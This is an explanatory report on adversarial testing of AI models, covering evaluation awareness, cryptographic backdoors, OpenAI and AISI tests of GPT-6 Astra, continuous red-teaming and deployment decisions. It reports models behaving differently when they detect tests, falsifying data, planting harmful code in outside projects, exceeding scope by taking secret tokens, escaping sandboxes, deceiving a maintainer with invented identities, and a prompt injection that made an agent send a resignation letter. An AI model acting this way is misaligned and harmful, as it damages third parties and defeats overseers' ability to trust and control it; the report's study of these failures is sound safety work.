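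One of the two main ways researchers have measured evaluation awareness is to ask the model. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and had models judge which were tests. Given one example from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the first as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

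The other way is to count how often a model mentions a test without being asked. Advanced models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can search this text for mentions of a test. Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage in six environments. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra's reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. These counts may be too low because they miss any recognition that the model doesn't write down.

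Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) left GPT-6 Astra out of one comparison because the model recognised the simulation too often for the results to be trustworthy.

Evaluation awareness weakens the evidence from a clean result more than the evidence from a failure. Suppose the school's testers can get an answer out of 90% of leaky helpers and never out of an acceptable one. If the school initially thought its helper was equally likely to be leaky or acceptable, a clean result would lower the probability that it is leaky from 50% to about 9%.

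Now suppose that half of all leaky helpers recognise the testers, perhaps because every test account is called Test Pupil, and refuse to give them any answers. A leaky helper then passes with probability

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55,

and a clean result cuts the probability that the helper is leaky only to about 35%. Hiring more teams hardly helps. If a helper recognises either every team or none, the probability can't fall below one third, however many teams fail. But if one team does get an answer, the school knows that the helper is leaky, just as it would have without any evaluation awareness.

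Kaur makes a similar point about tests in general. If a model behaves the same way whenever it detects a test, many tests may provide little more information than one. Positive controls can also mislead. If last year's model doesn't recognise the testers and this year's does, the testers' success against the old model overstates their chances against the new one.

Apollo found low rates of misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra but concluded that they were not substantial evidence about the model either way, given how much evaluation awareness it showed and how little time Apollo had. In a simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. OpenAI suggests treating tests in which a model reasons about its graders much like tests whose questions it saw in training.

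A failure found in testing can also mislead if the model misbehaved only because it recognised that it was in a simulation where nobody could get hurt. The failure still proves that the model can act this way, but perhaps not that it would do so when the harm is real.

### Faults that queries cannot reveal

Some faults may escape testers even if the prompts are realistic and the model never detects a test. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a system misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. Suppose the contractor who built the homework helper made it give away answers whenever a message contains a certain string of 20 random letters. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ such strings, so trying them all at a billion a second would take around 600 billion years.

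In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved a stronger result for classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or reject. Their method uses digital signatures, codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. A dishonest trainer adds a hidden check for a valid signature to a normal classifier. Ordinary applications practically never contain one, so the classifier treats them normally. But the trainer, who has the key, can change small details of any application to give it a valid signature, and the classifier then approves it.

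Testers would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the original and doctored classifiers differ. A stolen signature is also of little use because it works for only one loan application, whereas anyone who learned the helper's 20 letters could use them in every message.

The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as much of internet security does. It also assumes that testers can only send queries and have a realistic amount of computing power, and that somebody planted the backdoor on purpose. The proof isn't evidence that any released chatbot has a backdoor. Cryptography doesn't hide accidental faults, so testers have a better chance of finding them, although rare ones can still take an impractical number of tries.

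Testers who can examine the inside of a model may find faults that queries don't reveal. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish these kinds of access:

| Access | What testers receive | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's replies to queries | Attack by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Notice attacks that nearly worked |
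| White-box | The whole model, including its learned numbers | Design stronger attacks, study the model's internal activity, and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and internal test results | Trace the causes of faults and learn what the developer already knows |

White-box access can help testers study how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic describes suppressing internal activity associated with recognising tests. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests, which suggests that recognising them had been improving its behaviour.

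Even small gaps in access can limit what testers learn. Apollo could read GPT-6 Astra's reasoning for only two of its three days of testing. It had no access to the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's immediate predecessor, so it had to compare Astra's evaluation awareness with that of the older GPT-5.5.

Even with white-box access, testers can miss a planted backdoor. For some simpler kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues constructed backdoors that stay hidden from testers who have the complete model and its training data, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. A buyer worried about backdoors should therefore also ask who trained the model and who could have tampered with it. To address developers' fear that white-box access could lead to leaks, Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own analyses on a developer's computers without taking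 a copy of the model.

### Replaying real work

Developers can reduce some of these gaps by replaying real past tasks. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. It removed the last step of each conversation and had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each generate a new one. A language model simulated the tools so neither model could damage anything real, and an automated judge rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4.

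Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Neither received a level 4 flag, which covers actions that are part of a broader harmful plan. If the two models were equally prone to serious misbehaviour, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons. Milder flags also fell, from 19.46% of tasks for Sol to 13.62% for Astra, although Astra was flagged more often for searching for passwords and other credentials.

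OpenAI also checked how realistic the simulation was. It showed GPT-5.6 Sol the original and replayed versions of a task and asked which was real. Sol chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol's and 0.76% in the original work. Conventional tests can be far easier to spot. Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI risks* reports that the older GPT-5.2 recognized OpenAI's existing evaluations as tests 99.72% of the time, though OpenAI may have measured that differently.

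The tasks in which Astra mentioned being tested can't explain its lower number of flags. They made up 9.6% of the total, and even if Astra had suppressed all its serious misbehaviour in them, the true count would be only about 38 instead of 34. OpenAI also compared only the tasks in which neither model mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Astra may have recognised other tests without mentioning them, but if this was spread evenly, it would have to suppress misbehaviour in more than half of the tasks to account for the whole gap.

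The replay therefore gives good evidence that Astra misbehaves less often than Sol on this kind of work. Its estimate of the absolute rate, about one serious flag in 1,600 tasks, is less certain because it depends on what the judge detects. At that rate, a million similar tasks would produce more than 600 serious flags. OpenAI regards the result mainly as evidence about use inside the company, since outside customers have different tasks.

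The replays also couldn't show what trouble Astra might have got into over a long task of its own, because it began each final step in a situation that other models had created. Another limitation is that past work contains few examples of new kinds of use. According to Digital Today, OpenAI's earlier simulations predicted most risks well but were wrong by a factor of ten or more about "Calculator Hacking", OpenAI's name for a form of cheating by GPT-5.4.

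### AISI's simulated attacks

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's tests of the same model. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker hides harmful code in software that others rely on. AISI wanted to know whether the model would do this to outsiders when told only to solve a hacking exercise.

AISI used a language model to write 100 scenarios likely to tempt a model into such an attack, and ran each five times. In most scenarios, the model started with a summary of failed attempts at the exercise and found that it apparently had internet access. Other language models simulated the internet. AISI switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block hacking.

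GPT-6 Astra tried to plant harmful code in an outside project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios. Some runs ended before the model had finished an earlier stage, such as creating a fake account, so longer runs might have produced higher rates. OpenAI's system card, published more than three weeks earlier, gives a lower AISI figure for Astra of 12% (60 of 499 runs). Souly and colleagues say they made the simulation more realistic after early tests, which may explain some of the difference.

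Clearer instructions greatly reduced attacks in ten scenarios that had produced many in early testing. After AISI added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", the number of runs with attacks fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. In the same scenarios, Astra requested permission in 82% of runs. It always received an automatic message telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated that message as approval.

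Astra often reasoned about whether its surroundings were real, and Souly and colleagues think this may have caused some of the attacks. If it attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the results are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. But according to OpenAI's card, AISI warned that in earlier incidents other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their instructions. A model that attacks whenever it believes its surroundings are simulated is dangerous if it sometimes mistakes a real environment for a simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) quotes AISI's conclusion that it is "possible the model could attempt this unsanctioned behaviour" outside a simulation.

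Astra did better than Sol in OpenAI's replay and worse in AISI's test. Both results can be true because they concern different situations. OpenAI sampled everyday coding tasks, while AISI wrote scenarios in which honest methods had failed and a forbidden one was available. If one in 10,000 coding tasks resembled AISI's scenarios, OpenAI's sample would contain about five of them. At AISI's rates, Astra would attack in one or two of those and Sol probably in none, a difference too small to notice among 34 and 73 flags.

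The type of temptation also seems to matter. OpenAI ran a test with very hard hacking problems, in which a model could cheat by breaking into a nearby service that was off limits. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made a serious attempt to do so in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that the test covered only two planted services and doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary. AISI found that Astra often crossed a different boundary during similar work, which supports that warning. OpenAI's claim that Astra is better at "staying within its authorized scope" is therefore accurate for OpenAI's tests but too general.

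OpenAI and AISI did find a similar weakness. In one of OpenAI's replayed tasks, a member of staff asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read messages. OpenAI attributes misbehaviour in coding partly to models assuming that anything not explicitly forbidden is allowed. This fits AISI's finding that one sentence about scope prevented most of the attacks.

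A company that wants Astra for routine coding can learn more from OpenAI's replay, provided its tasks and permissions resemble those at OpenAI. A company that plans to leave Astra working unattended on difficult security problems should give more weight to AISI's test. OpenAI's filters would probably block many of the attacks AISI saw, but the company would need to test the complete product, with its own permissions and instructions, to find out how many.

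## What does continuous testing add to a test before release?

AISI and OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra around the time of its release, but a product built on the model keeps changing. Developers retrain the model, rewrite its instructions and connect new tools, while attackers share new tricks. Continuous adversarial testing repeats the attacks on a schedule or at every change, before and after release. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that AI companies are investing in tests they can use throughout a model's development, instead of relying only on a final assessment before launch.

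### One round of testing, step by step

If a contractor updates the school's homework helper every Friday, each update should trigger a round of tests. So should a newly published jailbreak, an incident in use, or a change to the software around the model, which is easy to overlook. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team found a way into an AI video service through an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program. A test that only sent prompts to the model would have missed this flaw.

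The contractor then reruns every attack that has worked before. Software engineers call this regression testing, because it shows whether an old fault has returned. The round also needs new attacks. Microsoft's team had tested more than 100 AI products by October 2024 and could no longer do all the work by hand, so it built PyRIT, a free toolkit that rewrites prompts, runs known attack strategies and scores the replies. People still decide which risks to pursue and work out how to combine weaknesses in different parts of a product.

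A program can judge most of the replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues found language models good enough at simple tasks such as spotting hate speech, but less reliable in medicine, computer security and weapons, where the team relied on experts. In a repeated test, the judge has to stay the same from week to week. If the contractor updates the judge and the helper on the same Friday, a jump in the failure rate could come from either. The contractor can find out which by running the old judge on the new replies.

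Next, somebody has to repair the fault. At Microsoft, the red team only reports faults, and the teams that build the products fix them. For the play trick, the contractor might retrain the helper, add a filter or change its instructions. It then retests the helper with the original play and with variations such as a puppet show. It also tries harmless requests, in case the helper now refuses to assist pupils who are writing a real play for drama class. Because a repair can introduce new risks, the contractor has to rerun the whole regression set as well. Microsoft used several rounds of attack and repair, called break-fix cycles, on its Phi-3 language models.

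Incidents in use become new tests. If a teacher finds a leaked answer, the contractor reconstructs the conversation and adds it to the regression set with some variations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a more serious incident, in which agents in one of its tests broke into another company's systems. OpenAI then took the hardest tasks from that test and planted forbidden targets nearby. This became the test in which GPT-5.6 Sol often went after the targets and GPT-6 Astra never did.

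### An attacker that learns

OpenAI has automated much of this cycle for ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for its user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that the company trained by reinforcement learning to attack this agent, rewarding it for successful attacks. The attacking model writes a prompt injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns the reasoning and actions the agent would produce on reading it. The attacker can then revise the injection and try again several times before settling on a final version.

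In one example, the attacker put an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. OpenAI reports that the attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI retrained the agent against the new attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it and gave the new version to all Atlas users. The company can also feed attacks by real criminals into the same process.

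OpenAI's attacker can read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't, so it has a good chance of finding an attack before they do. OpenAI's account is good evidence that the process finds and repairs faults, but weak evidence of how safe the agent has become, because it doesn't give the attack success rate before or after the update. An agent trained against one attacker may also learn to resist the kinds of attack that attacker tends to produce more than attacks in general. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, people found successful attacks in scenarios where an automated search failed.

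People outside the company can find attacks that its staff and programs would miss, and a standing bug bounty gives them a reason to keep searching after release. Anthropic ran its classifier bounties in separate rounds, but they show why repeating a bounty is useful, since participants found universal jailbreaks only in later rounds. A bounty that brings in no reports is weak evidence of safety, though, unless the developer knows that people are trying. Developers can also keep outsiders involved by recruiting them. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes a Microsoft alliance with universities, researchers and regional experts.

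### What repetition gains

Regression tests detect when an earlier fix has stopped working. If an update improves the helper's French but makes the play trick work again, the contractor can find out on Friday, before any pupil does. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in this way by replaying earlier jailbreaks, and it also has a team on call around the clock for new findings.

Repetition also shortens the time for which people can exploit a fault. Suppose a new trick starts circulating at a random moment, the contractor tests every *T* days, and each test independently has a probability *d* of finding the trick. The average wait until a test finds it is

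*T*(1/*d* − 1/2).

If each test has an even chance of finding the trick, the average wait is ten and a half days with weekly tests and about four and a half months with quarterly ones. The repair takes additional time. The formula assumes the tests can find the trick. If they never include anything like it, running them more often doesn't help.

A shorter wait matters most for attacks that people share, such as the one a pupil posts in the class chat. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that security work should make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker, and that repeated rounds of attack and repair may raise this cost more than a single round. They expect better defences to largely contain prompt injection without eliminating it, as happened with the buffer overflow, a common software flaw of the early 2000s. They base these views on experience and offer no measurements of how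 the cost has changed.

### How much evidence survives an update

Suppose the contractor tries 500 new attack prompts on each Friday's version, and the helper passes them all for a year. By the rule of three, each version's failure rate on such prompts is below about 3/500, or 0.6%. Pooling the 52 tests gives 26,000 clean prompts and a limit of about 3/26,000, or 0.012%. If pupils ask 3,000 questions a day and the prompts resemble them, the first limit allows 18 leaked answers a day and the second allows about one every three days.

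The lower limit from pooling the year's tests applies to the current version only if neither the helper nor the attacks changed all year. Suppose the first 51 versions never fail and the 52nd fails on average once in 200 prompts. The 52nd still has about an 8% chance of passing all 500 of its test prompts, and its true failure rate would then be more than 40 times the pooled limit.

The pooled limit does apply to the average failure rate of the 52 versions, provided that the attacks stayed comparable. If version *i* fails with probability *p*ᵢ, the chance that every version passes is approximately

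*e* to the power −500(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*₅₂).

This chance falls below 5% when the failure rates add up to more than 3/500. Dividing 3/500 by 52 gives the average of 0.012%. But the total could be divided among the versions in any way. If all of it belongs to the latest one, the limit for that version is 3/500, or 0.6%, the same as if the other 51 tests had never happened.

A contractor who thinks that most updates change little could count the old trials at a discount. If each update multiplies the weight of all earlier results by a fraction *w*, a long series of weekly tests is worth

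500(1 + *w* + *w*² + …) = 500/(1 − *w*)

trials of the current version.

| Assumption about each update | Equivalent clean trials | Limit on the current version's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier results lose all their weight | 500 | 0.6% |
| Earlier results lose half their weight | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Earlier results lose a tenth of their weight | about 5,000 | 0.06% |
| Nothing changed all year | 26,000 | 0.012% |

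How much to discount the old results is a judgement, and the pooled result depends heavily on it. The contractor can inform that judgement by keeping last week's version and trying the same new attacks on it and the current version. If the two respond alike almost every time, the old results deserve more weight. But the contractor will learn little from this comparison about rare failures, which are the reason for pooling results.

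An apparent improvement can also invalidate old test results. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that larger models often understand instructions in base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits, while smaller models may not. A small model may therefore resist such attacks only because it can't read them, and an upgrade could remove that protection. Safety training can sometimes carry over to new languages, but Microsoft had to test its multilingual Phi-3.5 models to learn this. They resisted jailbreaks surprisingly well in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, even though the later stage of training that included safety had been only in English.

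Evidence ages even if the developer never touches the product. A clean result from January concerns the attacks that testers knew in January.

### Learning the test

A regression set consists of attacks the developer has already dealt with, so the helper's score on it should approach 100% over time, even if its resistance to new attacks stays the same. This is a form of overfitting, in which a system does better on the examples its developer has worked with than on others of the same kind.

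Scale tried to avoid this problem with DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it built with the US government's CAISI, recently renamed CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* quotes Max Fenkell of Scale as saying that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so Scale keeps its data out of their reach. The concern is justified, though Scale has an interest in selling new tests. When GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a public test of hacking ability, OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material before, so it built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Prior exposure can make a model look more capable than it is in a test of ability, and safer than it is in a test of safeguards.

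Developers can measure overfitting by keeping some attacks out of training. The contractor might sort its known tricks into 60 families, train the helper against 40 and use the other 20 only for testing. It should divide them by family because the helper will probably refuse variations on a trick it was trained against. If the helper refuses 99% of the attacks it was trained against and 80% of the held-out ones, the 80% is the better guide to how it will do against next month's tricks. Even that may be too optimistic, since next month's attackers can design tricks specifically for this helper.

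OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It doesn't say how closely those jailbreaks resemble the ones in Astra's training. A separate figure for families of jailbreaks left out of training would show how much of the improvement is likely to extend to new attacks.

Held-out attacks also become less informative with reuse. If the contractor reads the failures and adjusts the helper, or repeatedly picks the version with the best held-out score, the helper gradually becomes fitted to those attacks too. The contractor then has to move them to the regression set and find new ones.

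### False alarms and lucky passes

The more often developers test, the more false alarms they get by chance. Suppose the helper fails on 1% of attack prompts, which the school accepts, and the contractor investigates whenever at least 10 of the 500 weekly prompts succeed. An unchanged helper has only about a 3% chance of triggering an investigation in a given week, but about an 81% chance of triggering at least one in a year. Staff who have investigated a few false alarms may take the next alarm less seriously.

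Raising the threshold to 14 reduces the yearly chance of a false alarm to about 3%. But if the helper's failure rate then doubles, the alarm goes off in only 13% of weeks, compared with 54% at the old threshold. It would be better to keep the threshold at 10 and, after any alarm, try another 500 new prompts and investigate only if at least 10 of those also succeed. The yearly chance of a false alarm is then about 5%, and the contractor catches a doubled failure rate in 29% of weeks. These thresholds are for detecting changes in a tolerable failure rate. If a single reproduced failure is dangerous enough, the contractor should act on it immediately.

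Repeated tests can also give false reassurance. Suppose the helper fails on average once in 200 prompts, and the contractor makes ten small changes that do not reduce its failure rate, testing after each one. Every version has about an 8% chance of passing a 500-prompt test without a failure, so there is a 57% chance that at least one of the ten will pass. If the contractor releases the first version that passes, it may have passed only by chance.

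To prevent this, developers should set a stopping rule before they see any results and report every round. AISI has published a tool called optstop that continues a test where the results are uncertain and stops it where the estimates are precise or stable enough. This is much safer than stopping at the first good result, but a crude rule of this kind could still stop too early after a short clean run, because identical results look very precise.

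### When the test does the damage

A chatbot that fails a test usually just produces text on a tester's screen, but an agent with hacking skills can do real damage during a test, especially if the testers have switched off its safeguards. This happened at several organisations in 2026.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from the intrusion, which also affected four accounts on other services. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion a week before OpenAI's announcement.

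The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them Claude gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The test instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but the test environment, run by an outside company called Irregular, was online by mistake. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code in a public software library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

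Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' alignment (how well their behaviour fits what people intend). This is reasonable for the runs in which Claude believed it was in a simulation, as its instructions had implied. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which eventually recognised in all four runs that the company was real but continued anyway. By contrast, an unreleased research model stopped once it realised that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison, so they can't establish that newer models behave better.

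OpenAI and Meta also reported that their models had reached the internet during tests at Irregular. According to SC Media, Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to the same issue. When one company tests several models, a buyer should therefore be careful about treating the results as independent evidence, because one mistake in the set-up can affect them all.

AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could find tools as a real attacker would, and it switched off the filters against hacking. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that AISI ran one test 122 times across seven models between 25 and 28 July. In ten runs an agent acted against real targets, and AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent, which nobody had instructed to deceive anyone, invented several online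 identities to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code, but a human reviewer rejected the code. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports AISI's conclusion that the incident caused no real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects.

The 122 runs were also not fully independent, because in the AISI incident one agent left messages and login details online, and agents in later runs found and used them. The runs may therefore provide less statistical evidence than 122 independent trials would. Anyone who repeats a test with live internet access has to check whether earlier agents have changed the conditions for later ones.

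Even a low rate of such incidents matters when tests run continuously. Six incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, so a developer doing 1,000 similar runs a day should expect an incident roughly every three and a half weeks. The estimate is rough because four of the six came from the same test, and the review may have missed some. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic later looked beyond its cybersecurity tests and found further, milder cases, some on US government websites.

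### New rules for risky tests

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it improved isolation, network controls and monitoring. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. It could resume most testing by 1 October, after it had tightened controls on internet access, introduced monitoring while tests run, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

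In October, Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal tests until it could establish that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable. The Tribune reports that Anthropic also dropped some public tests or moved them offline. Anthropic's new tools for blocking unsafe actions on the web stopped every case it had reported. That is a successful regression test, but it is weak evidence that the tools would stop a new kind of incident, because Anthropic already knew about those cases.

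US agencies followed on 16 October with ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and test highly capable agents, which The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises. The agencies recommend that testers allow network connections only to destinations on a strict list, through a monitored gateway. Testers should also consider planting canaries, decoys that reveal when an agent has gone outside its permitted area. The agencies recommend attacking these controls before relying on them. After an incident, testers should check that the monitoring and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agents.

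One simple check is to try to open an outside website from inside the test environment before each run. If the page loads, the environment isn't sealed. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking the possible routes to the internet would have helped reveal the problem at Irregular sooner. It also thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone online if its instructions had clearly stated which systems were in scope. That fits AISI's later finding that one sentence about scope prevented most of Astra's simulated attacks.

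Testers also need records that let them trace a mistake. SC Media argues that an evaluator that discovers a faulty set-up after three months should be able to tell each client whether their runs used it. Such records would also help clients interpret their results, because a model with accidental internet access may have found answers or tools that were unavailable to the models it was compared with.

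As a possible alternative, *Model-Driven Continuous Validation Using Adversarial Testing in a Digital Twin* (Singh, 2025) proposes attacking an isolated copy of an application while a second system only monitors the live version. The paper does not report testing such a system, and OpenAI's incident shows that a capable agent may escape from an isolated environment.

The new restrictions also make tests less realistic. An agent without internet access can't look up the tools that a criminal would use, so a test may underestimate what the agent can do. A simulated internet is safer than live access, but the agent may recognise the simulation and behave differently. Developers could run routine weekly tests offline and allow live access only for questions that offline tests can't answer, with a person monitoring the run and able to stop it.

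## How should test results enter a decision to deploy?

Whoever decides whether to deploy a system has to judge its residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place, including the risk from failures nobody has found. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small but never zero. Test results can help estimate the residual risk, but the decision-maker has to determine on other grounds how much risk is acceptable.

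### What a test result leaves out

Suppose two schools test the same homework helper, and both find that it gives away the answer to one question in 200. One school wants to use it for practice worksheets that nobody marks, and the other for coursework that counts towards a certificate. The first school can reasonably release the helper, but the second probably shouldn't, because a leaked answer does more harm in marked coursework.

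The number of questions also matters. A class that asks 100 questions a week will get a leaked answer about once a fortnight, while a national service that handles a million questions a day will leak 5,000 answers daily. The helper might still be worth running in either case if it teaches fractions to pupils who have nobody at home to ask. The school also has to consider what pupils would use instead. If they would otherwise use a general chatbot that gives them every answer, banning the helper would increase copying.

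Even if the school could measure all of this, it would still have to make a value judgement. Some pupils learn from the helper, while others do their coursework honestly and lose out when classmates copy. Measurement can't settle how much the first group must gain to justify the second group's loss. Developers face the same problem when a model helps thousands of people defend computer networks and a few people break into them.

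A red-team report can reveal unsafe behaviour in an AI agent, but the company deploying the agent still has to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and whether it can monitor the agent and withdraw it if something goes wrong (Bousetouane, 2026, *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*).

### A rule that links evidence to the costs of error

Decision theory offers a simple rule for combining the evidence with the stakes. Suppose the school must either release the helper now or delay it. Let the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable helper be 1, and the cost of wrongly releasing an unsafe one be *L*. If *p* is the probability that the helper is unsafe, given all the evidence, then releasing it has an expected cost of *pL* and delaying it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Releasing is the cheaper choice when

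*pL* < 1 − *p*,

which is the same as

*p*/(1 − *p*) < 1/*L*.

The left side is the odds that the helper is unsafe. If a wrongful release is 20 times as bad as a needless delay, the school should release the helper only when those odds are below 1 to 20, or a probability below about 4.8%.

Test results enter the decision through the likelihood ratio, which multiplies the school's starting odds that the helper is the one that fails more often. If those odds are even and *L* is 10, the likelihood ratio of a clean result must be below 1/10. By Kaur's formula, it takes 4,602 clean prompts to distinguish a helper that fails once in 1,000 prompts from one that fails half as often. If *L* is 100, it takes 9,204. But if the school had good reason to trust the helper and started with odds of 1 to 9, it would need only 211 at *L* = 10. A test that is long enough for a supplier with a good record can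 therefore be far too short for an unknown one.

The rule also shows when more testing can't help. Suppose there is a 2% chance that an unsafe helper would pass any number of prompts, perhaps because it detects the test or because the prompts miss its weak subject. The likelihood ratio of a clean result then can't fall below about 0.02. If the school starts from even odds and *L* is above 50, no number of passed prompts would justify a release. The school would need another kind of evidence, or a way to make a wrongful release less harmful.

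People who agree about every test result may still disagree about *L*. A developer loses revenue during a delay, while strangers may bear much of the harm from a bad release, so the developer's own *L* is likely to be lower than society's. The rule also simplifies by treating systems as either safe or unsafe, when risk is a matter of degree, and by ignoring what the school could learn by waiting. But to use it, the people deciding must at least state what they believe about the losses from a delay and from a bad release, which they can avoid doing when they use a phrase like "acceptable risk".

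### Releasing in stages

Developers usually have options between full release and delay. In a staged release, a developer starts with few users or limited abilities and widens access as evidence comes in.

Suppose *L* is 100, and the developer can first release the system to a twentieth of its users. If the system is unsafe, this limited release causes a twentieth of the harm of a full release. If the system is acceptable, the limited release gives up only 60% of the benefit, because the developer picks the users who need the system most. The expected losses, in units of one needless delay, are as follows.

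| Probability that the system is unsafe | General release | Limited release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.50 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 5.00 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 20.00 | 1.48 | 0.80 |

With these invented figures, a limited release is the best choice when the probability is between about 0.6% and 7.4%. A developer that is still moderately unsure after testing can therefore have good reason to restrict a system, even if it can't justify either a general release or a delay.

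The calculation assumes that harm shrinks in proportion to access. This assumption is reasonable for ordinary mistakes but less reasonable for deliberate misuse, because one malicious user among those selected may be enough to cause the harm. A first stage without incidents can also mislead the developer. If vetted security professionals use a model for three months without abusing it, the developer has learned little about what criminals would do with it.

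### An invented risk chain

A developer can estimate residual risk by multiplying the steps that lead to harm. The following figures are invented. Suppose people make 1,000 serious attempts a year to misuse a model, 2% of the attempts get past the safeguards, and 1% of those lead to real harm. The expected number of harmful events is

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.2 a year,

or about one every five years. If the events are independent, the chance of at least one in any given year is about 18%.

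Adversarial testing mainly informs the 2% success rate. If that figure comes from ten successes in 500 independent attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 3.7%, which gives between 0.1 and 0.37 events a year. The estimate also depends on the testers' attacks resembling real ones in skill and persistence.

Testing also provides some evidence about the 1%, because experts can check whether a jailbroken model's answers are correct. But they can't learn from transcripts how many people would act on those answers, or how many would have succeeded without the model. The 1,000 can't be estimated from testing at all and has to come from account records, police investigations or guesswork.

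The steps may also not be independent. The attackers who get past the safeguards are probably more skilled than the rest, and therefore more likely to do harm afterwards. Suppose the 1% came from a study of novices, but eight of the 20 successful attempts are by experts, who cause harm 10% of the time. The expected number of events is then

12 × 0.01 + 8 × 0.1 = 0.92,

more than four times the original estimate.

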